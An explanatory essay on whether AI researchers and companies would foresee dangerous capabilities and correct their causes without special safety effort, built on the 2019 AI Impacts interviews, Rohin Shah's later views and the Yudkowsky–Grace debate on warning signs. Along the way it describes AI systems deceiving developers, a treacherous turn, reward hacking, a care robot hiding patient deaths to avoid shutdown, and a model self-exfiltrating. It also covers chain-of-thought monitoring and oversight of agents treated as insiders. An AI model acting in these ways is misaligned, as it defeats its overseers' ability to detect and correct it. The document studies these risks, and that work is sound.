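# Whether AI researchers would foresee dangerous capabilities and act carefully before they appear

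## The question and where it came from

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety disagree about whether ordinary AI researchers and companies would, without pressure, foresee dangerous capabilities, understand them, and fix their causes before going further. Some expect the field to handle its hazards about as well as competent engineers do in other fields. Others expect researchers to miss the hazards, or to patch over them and continue. The dispute is at least as much about how people and institutions behave as about the technology.

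*Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*, a 2019 series by AI Impacts, raised the question clearly. Its stated purpose was to explore arguments for expecting advanced AI to be safe without special effort. Staff at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop and what may follow, spoke with five people between 6 August and 5 September. Ernest Davis was a professor of computer science at New York University. Paul Christiano worked on the safety team at OpenAI, a company that aims to build human-level AI. Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave were doctoral students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had debated the subject for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers are among the most pessimistic in the field. The most impressive AI systems of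 the time played games such as StarCraft and Dota, so all five were guessing how researchers would react to dangers that mostly lay ahead.

AI Impacts sought out optimists, so the interviews cannot show how common optimism was. It noticed Davis partly because of his critical review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that surpass human intelligence, as AI Impacts' *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks* explains. The optimism was also relative. Shah still put the chance of human extinction at roughly one in ten, and Gleave gave a 60 to 70% chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without extra safety work. These were spoken guesses from conversations that AI Impacts had not planned to publish when it held them, as its staff told readers of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*.

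In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) looked back on the project she had run with Robert Long. All five interviewees seemed to expect AI to improve without a sudden jump. Shah's main reason for optimism was that people would probably fix problems as they came up, and Gleave and Christiano gave the same reason among others. Bergal was struck by how little of this reasoning drew on technical knowledge of AI safety, although most of the five did technical research. A typical claim was that AI researchers would stop and correct a broken system rather than work around the fault and release it again. She thought economists or sociologists might be better placed than safety researchers to judge a claim like that.

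Her point is a reason to give the interviewees' expertise less weight. People who work in a field know their colleagues, which is some evidence, but Christiano said he knew little about the institutions in question. Bergal's impression was that MIRI's researchers expected the opposite behaviour, because developers would have incentives to work around problems and redeploy. A reader commented on *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that ordinary programmers do not stop and correct broken systems either, and asked what would make AI developers more careful.

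Shah had already raised the same point in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), where he said that whether the AI community would by default handle the problems that arise felt like "an important crux between me and others". Someone who changes their mind about a crux will probably change their mind about the larger disagreement too. He said two kinds of evidence could change his mind: past examples of how society handled a new technology, and studies of the way people in AI research think and act now. Christiano said he could learn from watching how well the relevant institutions solve comparable problems. Bergal suggested looking at recent cases in which people in technology fixed software faults, perhaps at a short-term cost to profits. Researchers can gather all of this evidence before advanced AI arrives.

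### What the terms mean

"By default" meant slightly different things in each conversation. Shah imagined that the AI safety field vanished, but that its finished work and the conscientious people already in ordinary AI research remained. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), the interviewers described a world with no separate safety movement, where effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good) did not push for AI safety. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Long left out both the safety institutes and regulation. This makes the optimist's case harder to defend, because fear of regulators is one of the ordinary reasons companies are careful.

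Here the phrase means what happens if AI researchers and companies follow their ordinary motives, with no added effort from people specially concerned about catastrophe. These motives include wanting to publish, to sell a product that works, to stay out of court and to stay alive. Nobody can observe this default directly. OpenAI and DeepMind, another leading AI company, already had safety teams in 2019, so when such a company behaves carefully, it is hard to tell why. Ordinary research and safety research also overlap. Gleave thought that people who had never heard of AI safety did the vast majority of the research that helps with it, often because they wanted a robot to do a task and could not get it to.

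A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. The harm may come from a person misusing the system or from misalignment, where the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Shah confined his estimate to misalignment. Davis thought nearly all the danger lay in misuse, and gave a less than 1% chance that autonomous AI would become one of humanity's major problems within two hundred years.

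Someone can be optimistic about one of these dangers but not the other. No company wants an AI system that works against it. But a developer may foresee that a system will be able to find security holes in a network and welcome that ability, because it is also worth money to network owners who want to close the holes.

AI progress is gradual if each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, and sudden if one is far more capable than anything before it. Shah pictured gradual progress as a system twice as capable as a human, followed by one three times as capable and then one four times. He would worry if the twice-as-capable system stayed the best for a few months and then someone deployed one ten thousand times as capable as a human. Writers on AI often call gradual progress "slow takeoff" and sudden progress "fast takeoff", which is misleading because gradual progress can still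 happen quickly. Gleave, for example, expected no jump but found it plausible that growth would become fast enough to double economic output in six months. Hanson asked how "lumpy" progress would be. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he cited a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement.

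### Four steps

To deal with a danger, researchers have to see it (before or soon after it appears), understand it, fix its cause, and hold back until they have fixed it. An ordinary software fault shows how these steps differ. Suppose an online shop lets customers check an order through a link that ends in the order number, and anyone who changes the last digit sees a stranger's name, home address and purchases.

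Developers can fix a fault in an order page only if they learn of it. They may notice it while writing the page, or a customer may mistype a digit and report the problem. If the developers test the page only with their own orders, and a support clerk tells the customer to reload it, the fault remains. Bergal raised a similar worry about AI with Shah, that a system might fail in ways its developers did not recognise and that they would go on to deploy a bigger one.

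An engineer can misdiagnose a problem even after the complaint reaches him. Suppose a website shows a customer someone else's order because the server checks whether visitors have logged in but not whether the order belongs to them. An engineer in a hurry may decide that the site stored an old copy of a page and showed it to the wrong person. He clears the stored copies and, when no further complaint arrives that week, closes the case. Shah discussed the equivalent mistake with AI Impacts, in which an AI system deliberately hides information and its developers conclude that it merely mishandled unfamiliar input. He found it hard to believe that they would not investigate further.

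To fix the cause, the shop has to make the server check ownership on every request, including those for invoices and returns. An easier change is to replace the order numbers with long random strings. Strangers can then no longer guess a link, but anyone who receives a forwarded one can still open the order, and the invoice page is as exposed as before. Such a change is a patch, which removes the visible symptom of a problem but leaves its cause in place. In his Alignment Newsletter, Shah wrote that the disagreement was likely about whether researchers would fix causes or settle for patches. He expected the machine learning community, the researchers whose methods let computers learn from data, to solve the problems "as opposed to applying a bandaid fix that doesn't scale".

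Suppose the proper repair takes two weeks. The shop can close the order page in the meantime and handle many more phone calls, or leave it open and hope nothing goes wrong. The engineers may do everything right and still be overruled because a manager wants the page up through the holiday season. But holding back is not always the right choice. Shah defended the continued use of AI systems that researchers knew to be unfair, arguing that the benefits outweighed the harm while the research went on. The case for stopping is stronger when the possible harm is worse and harder to undo.

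A problem has to pass all four steps, so being fairly confident in each step justifies less confidence in the whole. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four succeed only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Success at one step probably makes success at the others more likely, since a company that looks hard for faults is more likely to stop for them. That raises the chance that all four succeed, though never above nine in ten. The order of the steps can also vary. A cautious shop closes the page before it investigates.

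### Foresight and correction

Foresight means acting before a problem first appears, while correction means acting after mild failures but before severe ones. A developer who notices the missing check while writing the order page shows foresight. A shop that adds the check after one customer complains is making a correction, as long as it finishes before a thief tries each order number in turn and copies every address.

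Gleave told AI Impacts that he did not expect the research community to solve all the safety problems as far ahead as he would like. It seemed to him almost obsessed with flashy results, and it lacked the concern for reliability that he saw in aeronautical engineering. But he expected the problems to get a huge amount of attention once they became obvious, and he was reasonably hopeful that things would work out even with no safety community. Christiano similarly thought that people who are not worried now may worry when human-level AI is closer (Bergal 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*).

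Hanson relied so heavily on correcting problems as they appeared that he advised against doing much work in advance. He compared such early work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction, and he expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late. Davis told AI Impacts that people who build AI have to design for failure, as engineers in every field routinely do.

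The distinction affects what counts as evidence. If few researchers prepare for a danger nobody has encountered yet, that is evidence against their foresight, but not much evidence of how they would respond to a first accident. Correction works only if mild failures come before severe ones, someone interprets them correctly, and there is time to fix the problem in between. Sudden progress could eliminate both the mild failures and that time. Hanson accepted that if AI appeared all at once and beyond anyone's influence, the only chance to act would come beforehand, but he thought many people overestimated the probability of this scenario.

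### Who the researchers are

The interviewees spoke broadly of "the AI community" or "AI researchers", but different people are responsible for the four steps. Academics can study a hazard openly and publish what they find, but they usually cannot examine unreleased company systems. Staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, can see a new capability first, but their jobs, and often their shares, depend on the company's success. Safety specialists, who work in universities, non-profit institutes and companies, are the most likely to recognise a danger, though a strict reading of "by default" excludes those who entered the field because they feared catastrophe. Managers decide what a company releases and when, often relying on what others tell them.

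A favourable answer for one group therefore does not settle the question for the others. The engineer at the online shop could see, understand and repair the fault, but had no say over whether the page stayed open. Of AI Impacts' five interviewees, two were students, and the others were a professor, an economist and a member of a company's safety team. None was an executive who decides on releases, so their expectations are least authoritative about holding back releases.

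It may also be a mistake to focus on the typical member of any of these groups. A reader of Shah's newsletter objected that one or a few developers who did not recognise the problem would be enough to make something really dangerous. Another reader replied that this assumed sudden progress, which Shah did not expect.

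## The case that researchers will see problems and fix them

Rohin Shah was optimistic in 2019 because he expected each AI system to be only somewhat more capable than the last. Weak systems would therefore fail in survivable ways before stronger ones could cause a catastrophe. Before any system deceived its developers on a large scale, weaker ones would have tried it on a small scale and failed. He expected developers to heed these warning signs and fix the cause, since a catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else.

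When Shah's interviewers asked how likely things were to go well without extra safety work, he said "80 to 90%", then settled on 90% while objecting that nobody can predict the future. AI Impacts called the figure extremely rough in its summary and defined it as a 90% chance that, without additional intervention from longtermists, AI does not cause human extinction by working against humans. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, and many of them worry about AI. The figure does not cover people using AI to kill, or futures in which humanity survives but loses control. It also does not take other researchers' views into account. Shah later wrote that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%.

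### Gradual progress

Shah put more weight on gradual progress than on anything else. He guessed a 70% chance of doom if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he was even less confident in this number than in his others. Adam Gleave thought such a jump extremely unlikely. He told AI Impacts that before anyone trains a very capable system, someone will have trained others almost as capable, and that rich organisations already spend so much on computing power that a sudden large increase is unlikely. Robin Hanson also expected gradual progress, because he thought intelligence consists of many fairly narrow tools that people have to find one at a time.

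Shah did not go that far. Five months after his interview, he wrote in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, a newsletter about the AI Impacts conversations, that a few underlying abilities, such as learning from other people, let humans pick up almost any task. Once AI reaches human level in those abilities, it may overtake people at many tasks within a short time. Someone who only counted tasks would then see a jump, even though the underlying abilities had improved gradually.

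A reader of the newsletter suggested how a real jump could happen. A company might spend $1 billion on one automated search through designs for neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, and find a design for human-level AI when no earlier system had come close. Shah asked why nobody would have tried a $10 million search first. The reader agreed that someone probably would, and supposed that even a $100 million search might come just before the large one. Shah replied that ten times the money would buy at most ten times as many designs, and that extra tries soon stop helping much. If the quality of designs varied randomly between 0 and 1, the best of *n* designs would score *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 0.990 for a hundred designs and 0.999 for a thousand. The reader answered that human-level designs might be extremely rare, perhaps one in ten billion, so a larger search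 would have a much better chance of finding one. Shah replied that designs that almost reach human level should then be more common, perhaps one in a billion, and the smaller search would probably find one of those first.

Shah had the stronger argument in this exchange, but it was only about whether there would be a near miss. The reader also doubted that a near miss would alarm anyone, and Shah said he was more uncertain about that.

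Shah returned to the subject as head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. The interview was published in June 2026, but its host, Rob Wiblin, dates the recording to 4 December 2025. Shah stressed that he spoke for himself and not for the company. He thought it "pretty unlikely" that a new model would be unexpectedly capable. His team had worked with Epoch AI, a research group, to combine many tests of AI models since 2020 into one capability score. When they plotted the scores against release dates, the points fell close to a straight line. The score has the same faults as the tests, including that models are trained to do well on them. But those faults would have to be large to hide a jump,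 and a steeper slope would still be gradual enough for Shah's argument.

Faster progress would, however, leave less time to correct problems. Shah expects AI systems eventually to speed up AI research, so that progress stays smooth relative to the computing power and labour put into it but becomes very fast in calendar time. He argues that the same systems could also speed up safety research if companies devote computing power to it. The first automated researchers will probably also be so expensive that the acceleration takes years rather than months. He doubted that governments would use AI to speed up their own work.

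### Small deceptions before large ones

In 2019 Shah found it hard to imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people. He thought that if a system pursued its own aims without accounting for human interference, people would soon notice and switch it off. He also said he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system in a less harmful deception first. He allowed for one exception, in which people hand more and more of the economy to AI systems that never deceive anyone, until humans no longer have much say.

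But a system capable of serious deception may be able to tell when deception would fail. It could then behave well until it was strong enough to win, which writers on AI call a treacherous turn, and developers would see no small deceptions to learn from. When AI Impacts asked what might change his mind, Shah could not think of evidence that would convince him an AI would take a treacherous turn without first having tried to deceive people. In the comments on his newsletter, he asked why an AI would not first deceive in ways people can detect, as children do.

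By 2025 he took the objection more seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that an AI might do nothing suspicious until it had the power to succeed, and that safety methods would have to keep working past that point. He replied that researchers can study the underlying difficulties beforehand, including how to oversee a system more capable than its overseer and how to work out what is happening inside it. But researchers still cannot test the finished method on a system that could take over.

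Much then depends on whether people can see what an AI system is doing. In 2019 Shah hoped that more capable systems would be easier to understand because they would use human concepts such as objects and causes. Researchers might even find a part of the network that responds when one person in a dialogue is deceiving another. In 2025 he talked more about the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while it works through a problem. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before it has to write something down, so it cannot reason at length without leaving a trace. The trace is readable because models first learn from human writing, and developers or other AI systems can check it for signs of deception. Shah did not expect this to last forever, and his median guess was that it would remain useful for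 another four or five years.

By the time of that interview, researchers had published small examples of models lying, scheming and reward hacking. These look like what Shah had predicted, but after studying the details, he found most of them unlike the danger he had in mind. Some models seemed to be playing an incompetent villain from science fiction, and others were protecting values that their developers had arguably given them. He also argued that developers train models on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. A model trained that way might well learn to cheat for a quick reward, but he saw no particular reason for it to plan to take over the world.

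He may be right about each case. But a small deception only serves as a warning if the people who see it think it is related to the large one they fear. Shah had found it hard to believe that developers would see an AI hide information and fail to investigate. He did investigate, but he came away largely reassured. A pessimist could describe the same events as a missed warning. Shah did say what would change his mind. It would be "a big deal" to him if an audit caught a model planting a security flaw in order to copy itself out of the company, and he expected that this would persuade many other people too.

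### Why one safe model does not vouch for the next

Shah distinguished between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A developer can estimate the next model's abilities from the last one's, with a margin for error. In his view, Google DeepMind therefore does not need to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities before every release, as long as it set its warning thresholds low enough. But a model's tendency to misbehave could change sharply between versions, because small changes in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, can have large effects. If the argument for a model's safety depends on its good behaviour, the company has to test that model before release.

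Shah's later account qualifies the case from 2019, which held that gradual progress would let researchers learn from each system what to expect of the next. On the later account, researchers can foresee the next model's abilities this way, but a well-behaved model may still have a badly behaved successor.

When Wiblin pressed Shah on the case for optimism, Shah gave little weight to the fact that current models mostly do as people ask. At the start of his career, he had worried about systems whose arguments people could not follow and whose reasoning they could not check. Models in 2025 were not like that, so he learned little about superhuman ones from success with them. He was still optimistic about avoiding catastrophic misalignment. He considered it plausible enough to work on, but had never seen a compelling reason to expect it by default. He also still thought researchers would see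 many of the problems in advance and do something about them.

Shah's team therefore plans between three months and five years ahead, depending on the subject, and does not try to solve every problem that superintelligent AI might raise. If the team found itself unprepared for the next stage, he said, the response might include slowing down, pausing or talking to governments.

### Developers would die too

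Shah expected developers to show restraint out of self-interest. A country can gain something by threatening a rival with nuclear weapons, but a developer gains nothing from an AI that kills everyone, including the developer. Going a little faster than a competitor brings a little more power but slightly raises the risk of extinction, and the extra power isn't worth the extra risk. If everyone else is cautious, no developer gains by being reckless. Shah said this reasoning would fail if some developers didn't believe in the danger, or if a small lead were enough to give one of them lasting dominance.

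A reader objected that many people in the energy industry ignore or play down the risks of climate change, and predicted that AI would go the same way. The reader expected AI to bring in huge profits and visible benefits, experts to disagree about how serious the danger was, and the question to become political. Shah replied that climate change does little harm to the heads of energy companies personally, whereas misaligned AI could kill the heads of AI companies. If a strong warning made everyone aware of the danger, and aware that others knew too, he expected developers to stop until they had solved the problem. He accepted that lesser accidents would not be enough. Developers would have to predict that running a particular program might kill everyone, and roughly agree on how likely that was. Within about a week he had become less optimistic about avoiding a race, mostly from talking to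 AI governance researchers, though he remained broadly hopeful.

An executive who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill him has no selfish reason to wait, even if he is wrong. In the 2025 interview, Shah said the main obstacle to a worldwide pause was that people do not agree AI is going to take over, and that good scientific evidence would do the most to settle the question. The common knowledge he had counted on in his newsletter did not yet exist, but he did not think it was needed yet, because he thought the next step in scaling up AI was safe.

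### Causes and patches

Shah cited fairness as evidence that AI researchers correct faults. Someone noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people unfairly, and a great deal of research followed. This is good evidence that researchers notice problems and try to understand them, but weaker evidence that they fix them, since Shah himself wrote that nobody considered unfairness solved.

A reader who worked through the machine learning literature offered a less flattering example. Around 2014, researchers began using a new kind of image generator that produced strikingly realistic pictures but left out entire classes of images. According to the reader, they took some time to notice the omission and longer to respond, and their fixes were makeshift. Shah agreed that the field often behaves this way, but only where the results don't immediately matter, and he asked for an example of a quick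 fix that had done real harm.

The reader cited the official investigation of an Uber test car that had killed a pedestrian. As the reader interpreted it, the car's software could not reliably distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones, so the engineers had made it hold back from evasive action even when it detected an imminent collision. They chose this workaround even though they had every reason to fear an accident. Another reader mentioned that DeepMind had taken great care in designing the system that cools Google's data centres. The care that developers take evidently varies a good deal between companies and projects.

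Shah thought a failure much less severe than the Chernobyl nuclear disaster would be enough to make developers careful. His example was a care robot that reported its patients were well so that nobody would shut it down, until one of them died. The reader pointed to an existing algorithm that had directed extra medical care to the wrong patients because its designers had given it the wrong objective. Shah had not heard of it, which the reader took as a sign that lesser failures go unnoticed, while admitting this might be unfair.

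Shah revised his expectation in response. He now thought researchers would take the danger more seriously if they believed AGI was near and saw an AI cause harm while "knowing" that its developers did not want it. This standard is harder to meet, which makes another of the reader's worries harder to dismiss. If only a shocking failure changes behaviour, the first system able to produce one may come shortly before systems that nobody can control. Even a developer who wants to fix the cause may be slow to do so, since Shah says companies can make only a few safety changes at a time.

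### More people and better tools

Gleave doubted that the AI researchers of 2019 would pay more attention to reliability until they faced strong outside or commercial pressure, but he was optimistic about later researchers. He said that most of the field considered safety work premature, and that nearer the time there would naturally be "100s of times more people working on the problem", with better tools. Some commercial pressure already existed, because a company has to solve part of the safety problem to make a useful product. Developers were finding that they could not write down exactly what they wanted a system to do, and had begun training systems to imitate people instead.

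Surveys that Google DeepMind used to run among its own researchers give this view some support. Shah recalled that when the company asked what had changed people's minds about safety, all but one named an improvement in AI's abilities, such as the release of GPT-4. This is one person's memory of answers at one company, and researchers who change their minds about safety don't always change their work.

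Help also has to arrive in time, and Gleave warned that some technical problems could appear without much notice. He gave a 20 to 30% chance that researchers would solve the safety problem by default unless they were completely careless, and about a 10% chance that it was so hard that probably nothing would help. In most of the remaining cases, he thought deliberate safety work might determine whether the problem was solved. In 2025, when he was running the research organisation FAR.AI, The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety* described him as cautiously optimistic that several layers of defence could manage the risks, given proper planning and meticulous design. That optimism assumes deliberate effort, so it is little evidence of what would happen without it.

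In Shah's summary, Paul Christiano saw many "saving throws", a term from games in which a roll of the dice lets a player escape harm. There might be no problem at all, a little effort might be enough to cope with it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. Any one of these would prevent disaster. If there were three such chances, each independent and 50% likely to work, disaster would follow one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125). They are probably not independent, however, because developers who ignore a fault will also be bad at agreeing to stop. Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve the loss.

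He reasoned partly that few things can each destroy a tenth of the future's value, because otherwise hardly any value would be left. Several readers objected that this shows where to direct effort, not how likely disaster is. One of them imagined falling from a 90-storey building. Most of the expected value lies in the cases where there is a net below, so it makes sense to plan for those, but a net is still very unlikely.

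AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* notes that he wanted to build safe AI systems able to compete with unsafe ones, so that developers would give up little by being careful. He was also encouraged that well-defined problems about algorithms are usually solved within ten years or turn out to be provably impossible, and he thought a proof of impossibility would help people agree not to build unsafe systems. Shah doubted that AI safety was well-defined enough for this rule to apply.

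Hanson compared an AI to an agent, in the economist's sense of someone who acts on another's behalf without constant supervision. He said the losses from such arrangements are limited even when the agent is smarter than the person it acts for. Shah agreed with almost everything else Hanson said, but thought this claim was "crazy" for perfectly rational agents. Neither he nor others who searched had found many papers supporting it. Although Hanson advised against much early work, he wanted perhaps a hundred people to keep watch. He feared that thousands of enthusiasts predicting doom would lead the public to ignore the subject.

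That advice was easier to accept alongside his forecast that human-level AI was probably centuries away and his view that the boom of the 2010s resembled earlier ones that had achieved little. The forecast now looks much less plausible. By 2025 Shah, who expected slower progress than many in his field, thought AI systems might match human AI researchers in about a decade. Waiting for clearer signs is much riskier when the whole process may take ten years.

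### Sleepwalking, and normal technology

The philosopher Stefan Schubert gave a more general reason to distrust predictions of disaster. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he argued that forecasters tend to imagine people sleepwalking into a bad outcome and underrate how hard they will work to avoid it. His examples include Karl Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000 because many stored only the last two digits of the year.

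The computer fault had a known cause, a known remedy and a fixed date, and AI misalignment so far has none of these. Programmers also corrected the dates partly because other people had spent years warning them, so they might not have done it by default. If forecasts of disaster help to prevent disasters, the bias is a reason for optimism about the outcome, but not a good reason to stop giving warnings.

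Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply a similar confidence in ordinary institutions to AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations adapted to them slowly. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. They argue that people will want to see a system work well on minor decisions before trusting it with important ones, and that a system that follows instructions in absurd or harmful ways will fail at that stage. Shah's argument relies on each AI model being only a little more capable than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can allow faster technical progress because it relies on the time people take to put a technology to use.

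But slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection if the trouble starts inside an AI company. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned model could more easily cause harm there than among the public, because companies give their internal systems far more permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat this as a familiar security problem and give each system only the access it needs. Shah's team at Google DeepMind was planning a similar approach, in which it would treat AI agents as potentially hostile insiders, make them justify each permission request in writing, and monitor what they did. In December 2025 he described this work as important and "very nascent".

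## The case that researchers will miss or ignore the danger

Pessimists doubt that weak AI systems will fail before strong ones do, that researchers will recognise what went wrong, and that developers will correct the cause. If any one of these doubts is right, the danger will remain. Paul Christiano thought the disagreement came mostly from an attitude he found common in machine learning: people will try a lot of things, some problems will come up, and they will probably solve them. In the interview Bergal quotes, he added that very few people in the field shared MIRI's strong intuition that the problems are hard, or even understood where it came from.

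### No fire alarm

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nothing short of AGI itself would convince everyone that it was time to start safety work. He was responding to a view he often heard, that AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful safety work yet and researchers should start when it came closer. If he is right, researchers may have plenty of signs of danger and still not act.

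He began with an experiment by the psychologists Latane and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They asked people to fill in questionnaires in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent in the wall. The smoke was reported by 75% of the participants who sat alone. Others sat with two actors who, as Macmillan's psychology textbook describes it, looked up briefly and went back to their questionnaires. Only 10% of these participants reported it. The psychologists also tested eight groups of three real participants. Nobody reported the smoke in five of those groups, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each person had independently had a 75% chance of reporting it, somebody would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.984), but somebody did in only 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain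 a difference that large.

Yudkowsky thought that people in the room were afraid of looking foolish. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so each sees only people who look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, because most alarms are false. But once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

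Yudkowsky did not think any advance in AI could do the same job, because people can always argue about what an advance means. Researchers don't know in advance which tasks require real intelligence, and the first impressive task a machine manages is likely to be one that has a shortcut. Some people had expected a program to need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, impressed Yudkowsky more because its methods looked more general. But he admitted he didn't know whether it meant AGI was ten years away, and he didn't think anyone else knew either.

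Leading researchers had written about what would persuade them that AGI was close, but Yudkowsky found their standards useless as warnings. Some would believe it when they could see how to build AGI with the tools they had, which would leave little time to prepare. Others would believe it when their own work stopped feeling difficult. But companies pay their best researchers to do whatever is still difficult, so that feeling may never go away. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier, yet experts were still struggling with harder problems. A third group wanted to be impressed by a machine's intelligence in conversation. Many people have since had that experience with chatbots, but it has not settled whether AGI is close.

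### Inventors who misjudged their own inventions

Yudkowsky also argued that experts can be badly wrong about how close a technology is, even when they are building it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a field's leaders can't see three years ahead, the average researcher has even less chance, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know.

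He picked these examples because they support his point, and he did not count the inventors who judged correctly. He accepted that people who said flight was decades away had been right for a long time. Some details of the Wright story are also uncertain. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI to their 2025 book, gives Wright's estimate as a thousand years and calls it dejected. A remark made in low spirits is poor evidence of what Wright would have said after careful thought.

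The larger limitation is that these people misjudged the timing, and a researcher can foresee a danger without knowing when it will arrive. Soares and Yudkowsky mention the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly. He warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, the same year that Fermi was so doubtful, but he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. Most people learned of the bomb only from the news about Hiroshima, partly because physicists had kept their work secret. This history is a problem for anyone who plans to start work a few years before AGI arrives, but less of a problem for someone willing to prepare without a date. Yudkowsky recommended preparing without one, and borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years,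 people would start thinking about it immediately.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent researchers at a conference to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do with AI in the next two years. He wanted to test how much thought lay behind confident claims that AGI was distant. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then between 50 and 60%. Within months, researchers had reached about 70%, which didn't refute the forecast but made it look much less safe. Good forecasters might also hesitate over such a question, but someone who can't answer it has little basis for ruling out capabilities over the next ten years.

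### Whether people improve after a scare

Adam Gleave's optimism depended on the field paying far more attention to safety once the problems became obvious. Yudkowsky expected a field that handles early warnings badly to handle later ones badly too, because people who are making many mistakes at once can't suddenly correct them all. He called this "the law of continued failure" and illustrated it with an imaginary country that protects its citizens' bank accounts with nine-digit passwords and stores them unencrypted. When thieves steal a hundred million of the passwords, he argued, the country will probably respond badly, because a country able to respond well would never have used such a system.

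Yudkowsky had seen a smaller version of this when MIRI was short of money. People who had given last year usually gave again, while those who had planned to give "next year" were often still planning to give next year. He acknowledged that some students had a good reason to wait and donated once they had jobs. His law is plausible for people who have ignored a danger they already understood. It is less convincing for researchers who put off the work because they sincerely believe the danger is remote, since new evidence could change that belief. Yudkowsky's answer was that they should spend a couple of hours every six months on the best safety plan they can devise and publish it, and researchers who won't do even that are probably not waiting for evidence.

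### Grace's reply

Katja Grace responded to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), written for AI Impacts. She agreed that embarrassment probably makes people less careful, but doubted that people usually escape danger, even fires, in the way he described. People often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment that added an alarm, participants surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. Grace suspected that real alarms help mainly by alerting people who are asleep or elsewhere in the building. Where people do file out together, as in schools and dormitories, they often do so because someone in authority will be annoyed if they stay.

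Grace thought groups usually deal with danger by talking about it. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Their worry rises or falls as they compare impressions, and each person who leaves makes it easier for the next to leave. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. She pointed out that concern about the ozone layer and about early genetic engineering had grown this way from a few worried scientists, with no single event that convinced everyone.

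Grace also questioned what the smoke experiment had shown. Participants who stayed silent told the psychologists they had decided there was no fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two thought it was a gas that would make them answer the questionnaire truthfully, and this did not bother them. If they were sincere, the calm of the others had changed what they thought the smoke was, so they stayed silent through misjudgment as well as a lack of courage. Grace added that the groups might have been behaving reasonably, since three people have more evidence between them than one and the smoke was harmless.

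People may also hold back for reasons other than embarrassment. In another experiment in Macmillan's textbook, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure. Every participant who thought nobody else was listening went to help, 85% before the seizure ended. Of those who thought four other people could hear it too, only 31% tried to help before it ended. Grace noted that people hold back like this even when the others can't see what they do. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists diffusion of responsibility among the causes, meaning that each person feels less need to act when others could. That could easily happen at an AI company, where an engineer who notices something odd may assume that the safety team already knows.

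Bystanders seem more likely to act outside the laboratory. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a later study of video recordings from several countries, which found that bystanders usually intervene in real public fights and that someone is more likely to help when more people are around. But a fight is easy to recognize, while signs of danger from AI will probably be ambiguous, like smoke from a vent that might be steam.

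Grace gives good reasons to expect a response, but not a fast one. She admits that the usual mixture of evidence, argument and a few brave people does not look "obviously up to the challenge". Scientists have time for a slow discussion if the danger grows slowly. But if they take ten years to agree about a warning and AI becomes uncontrollable in five, they will agree too late.

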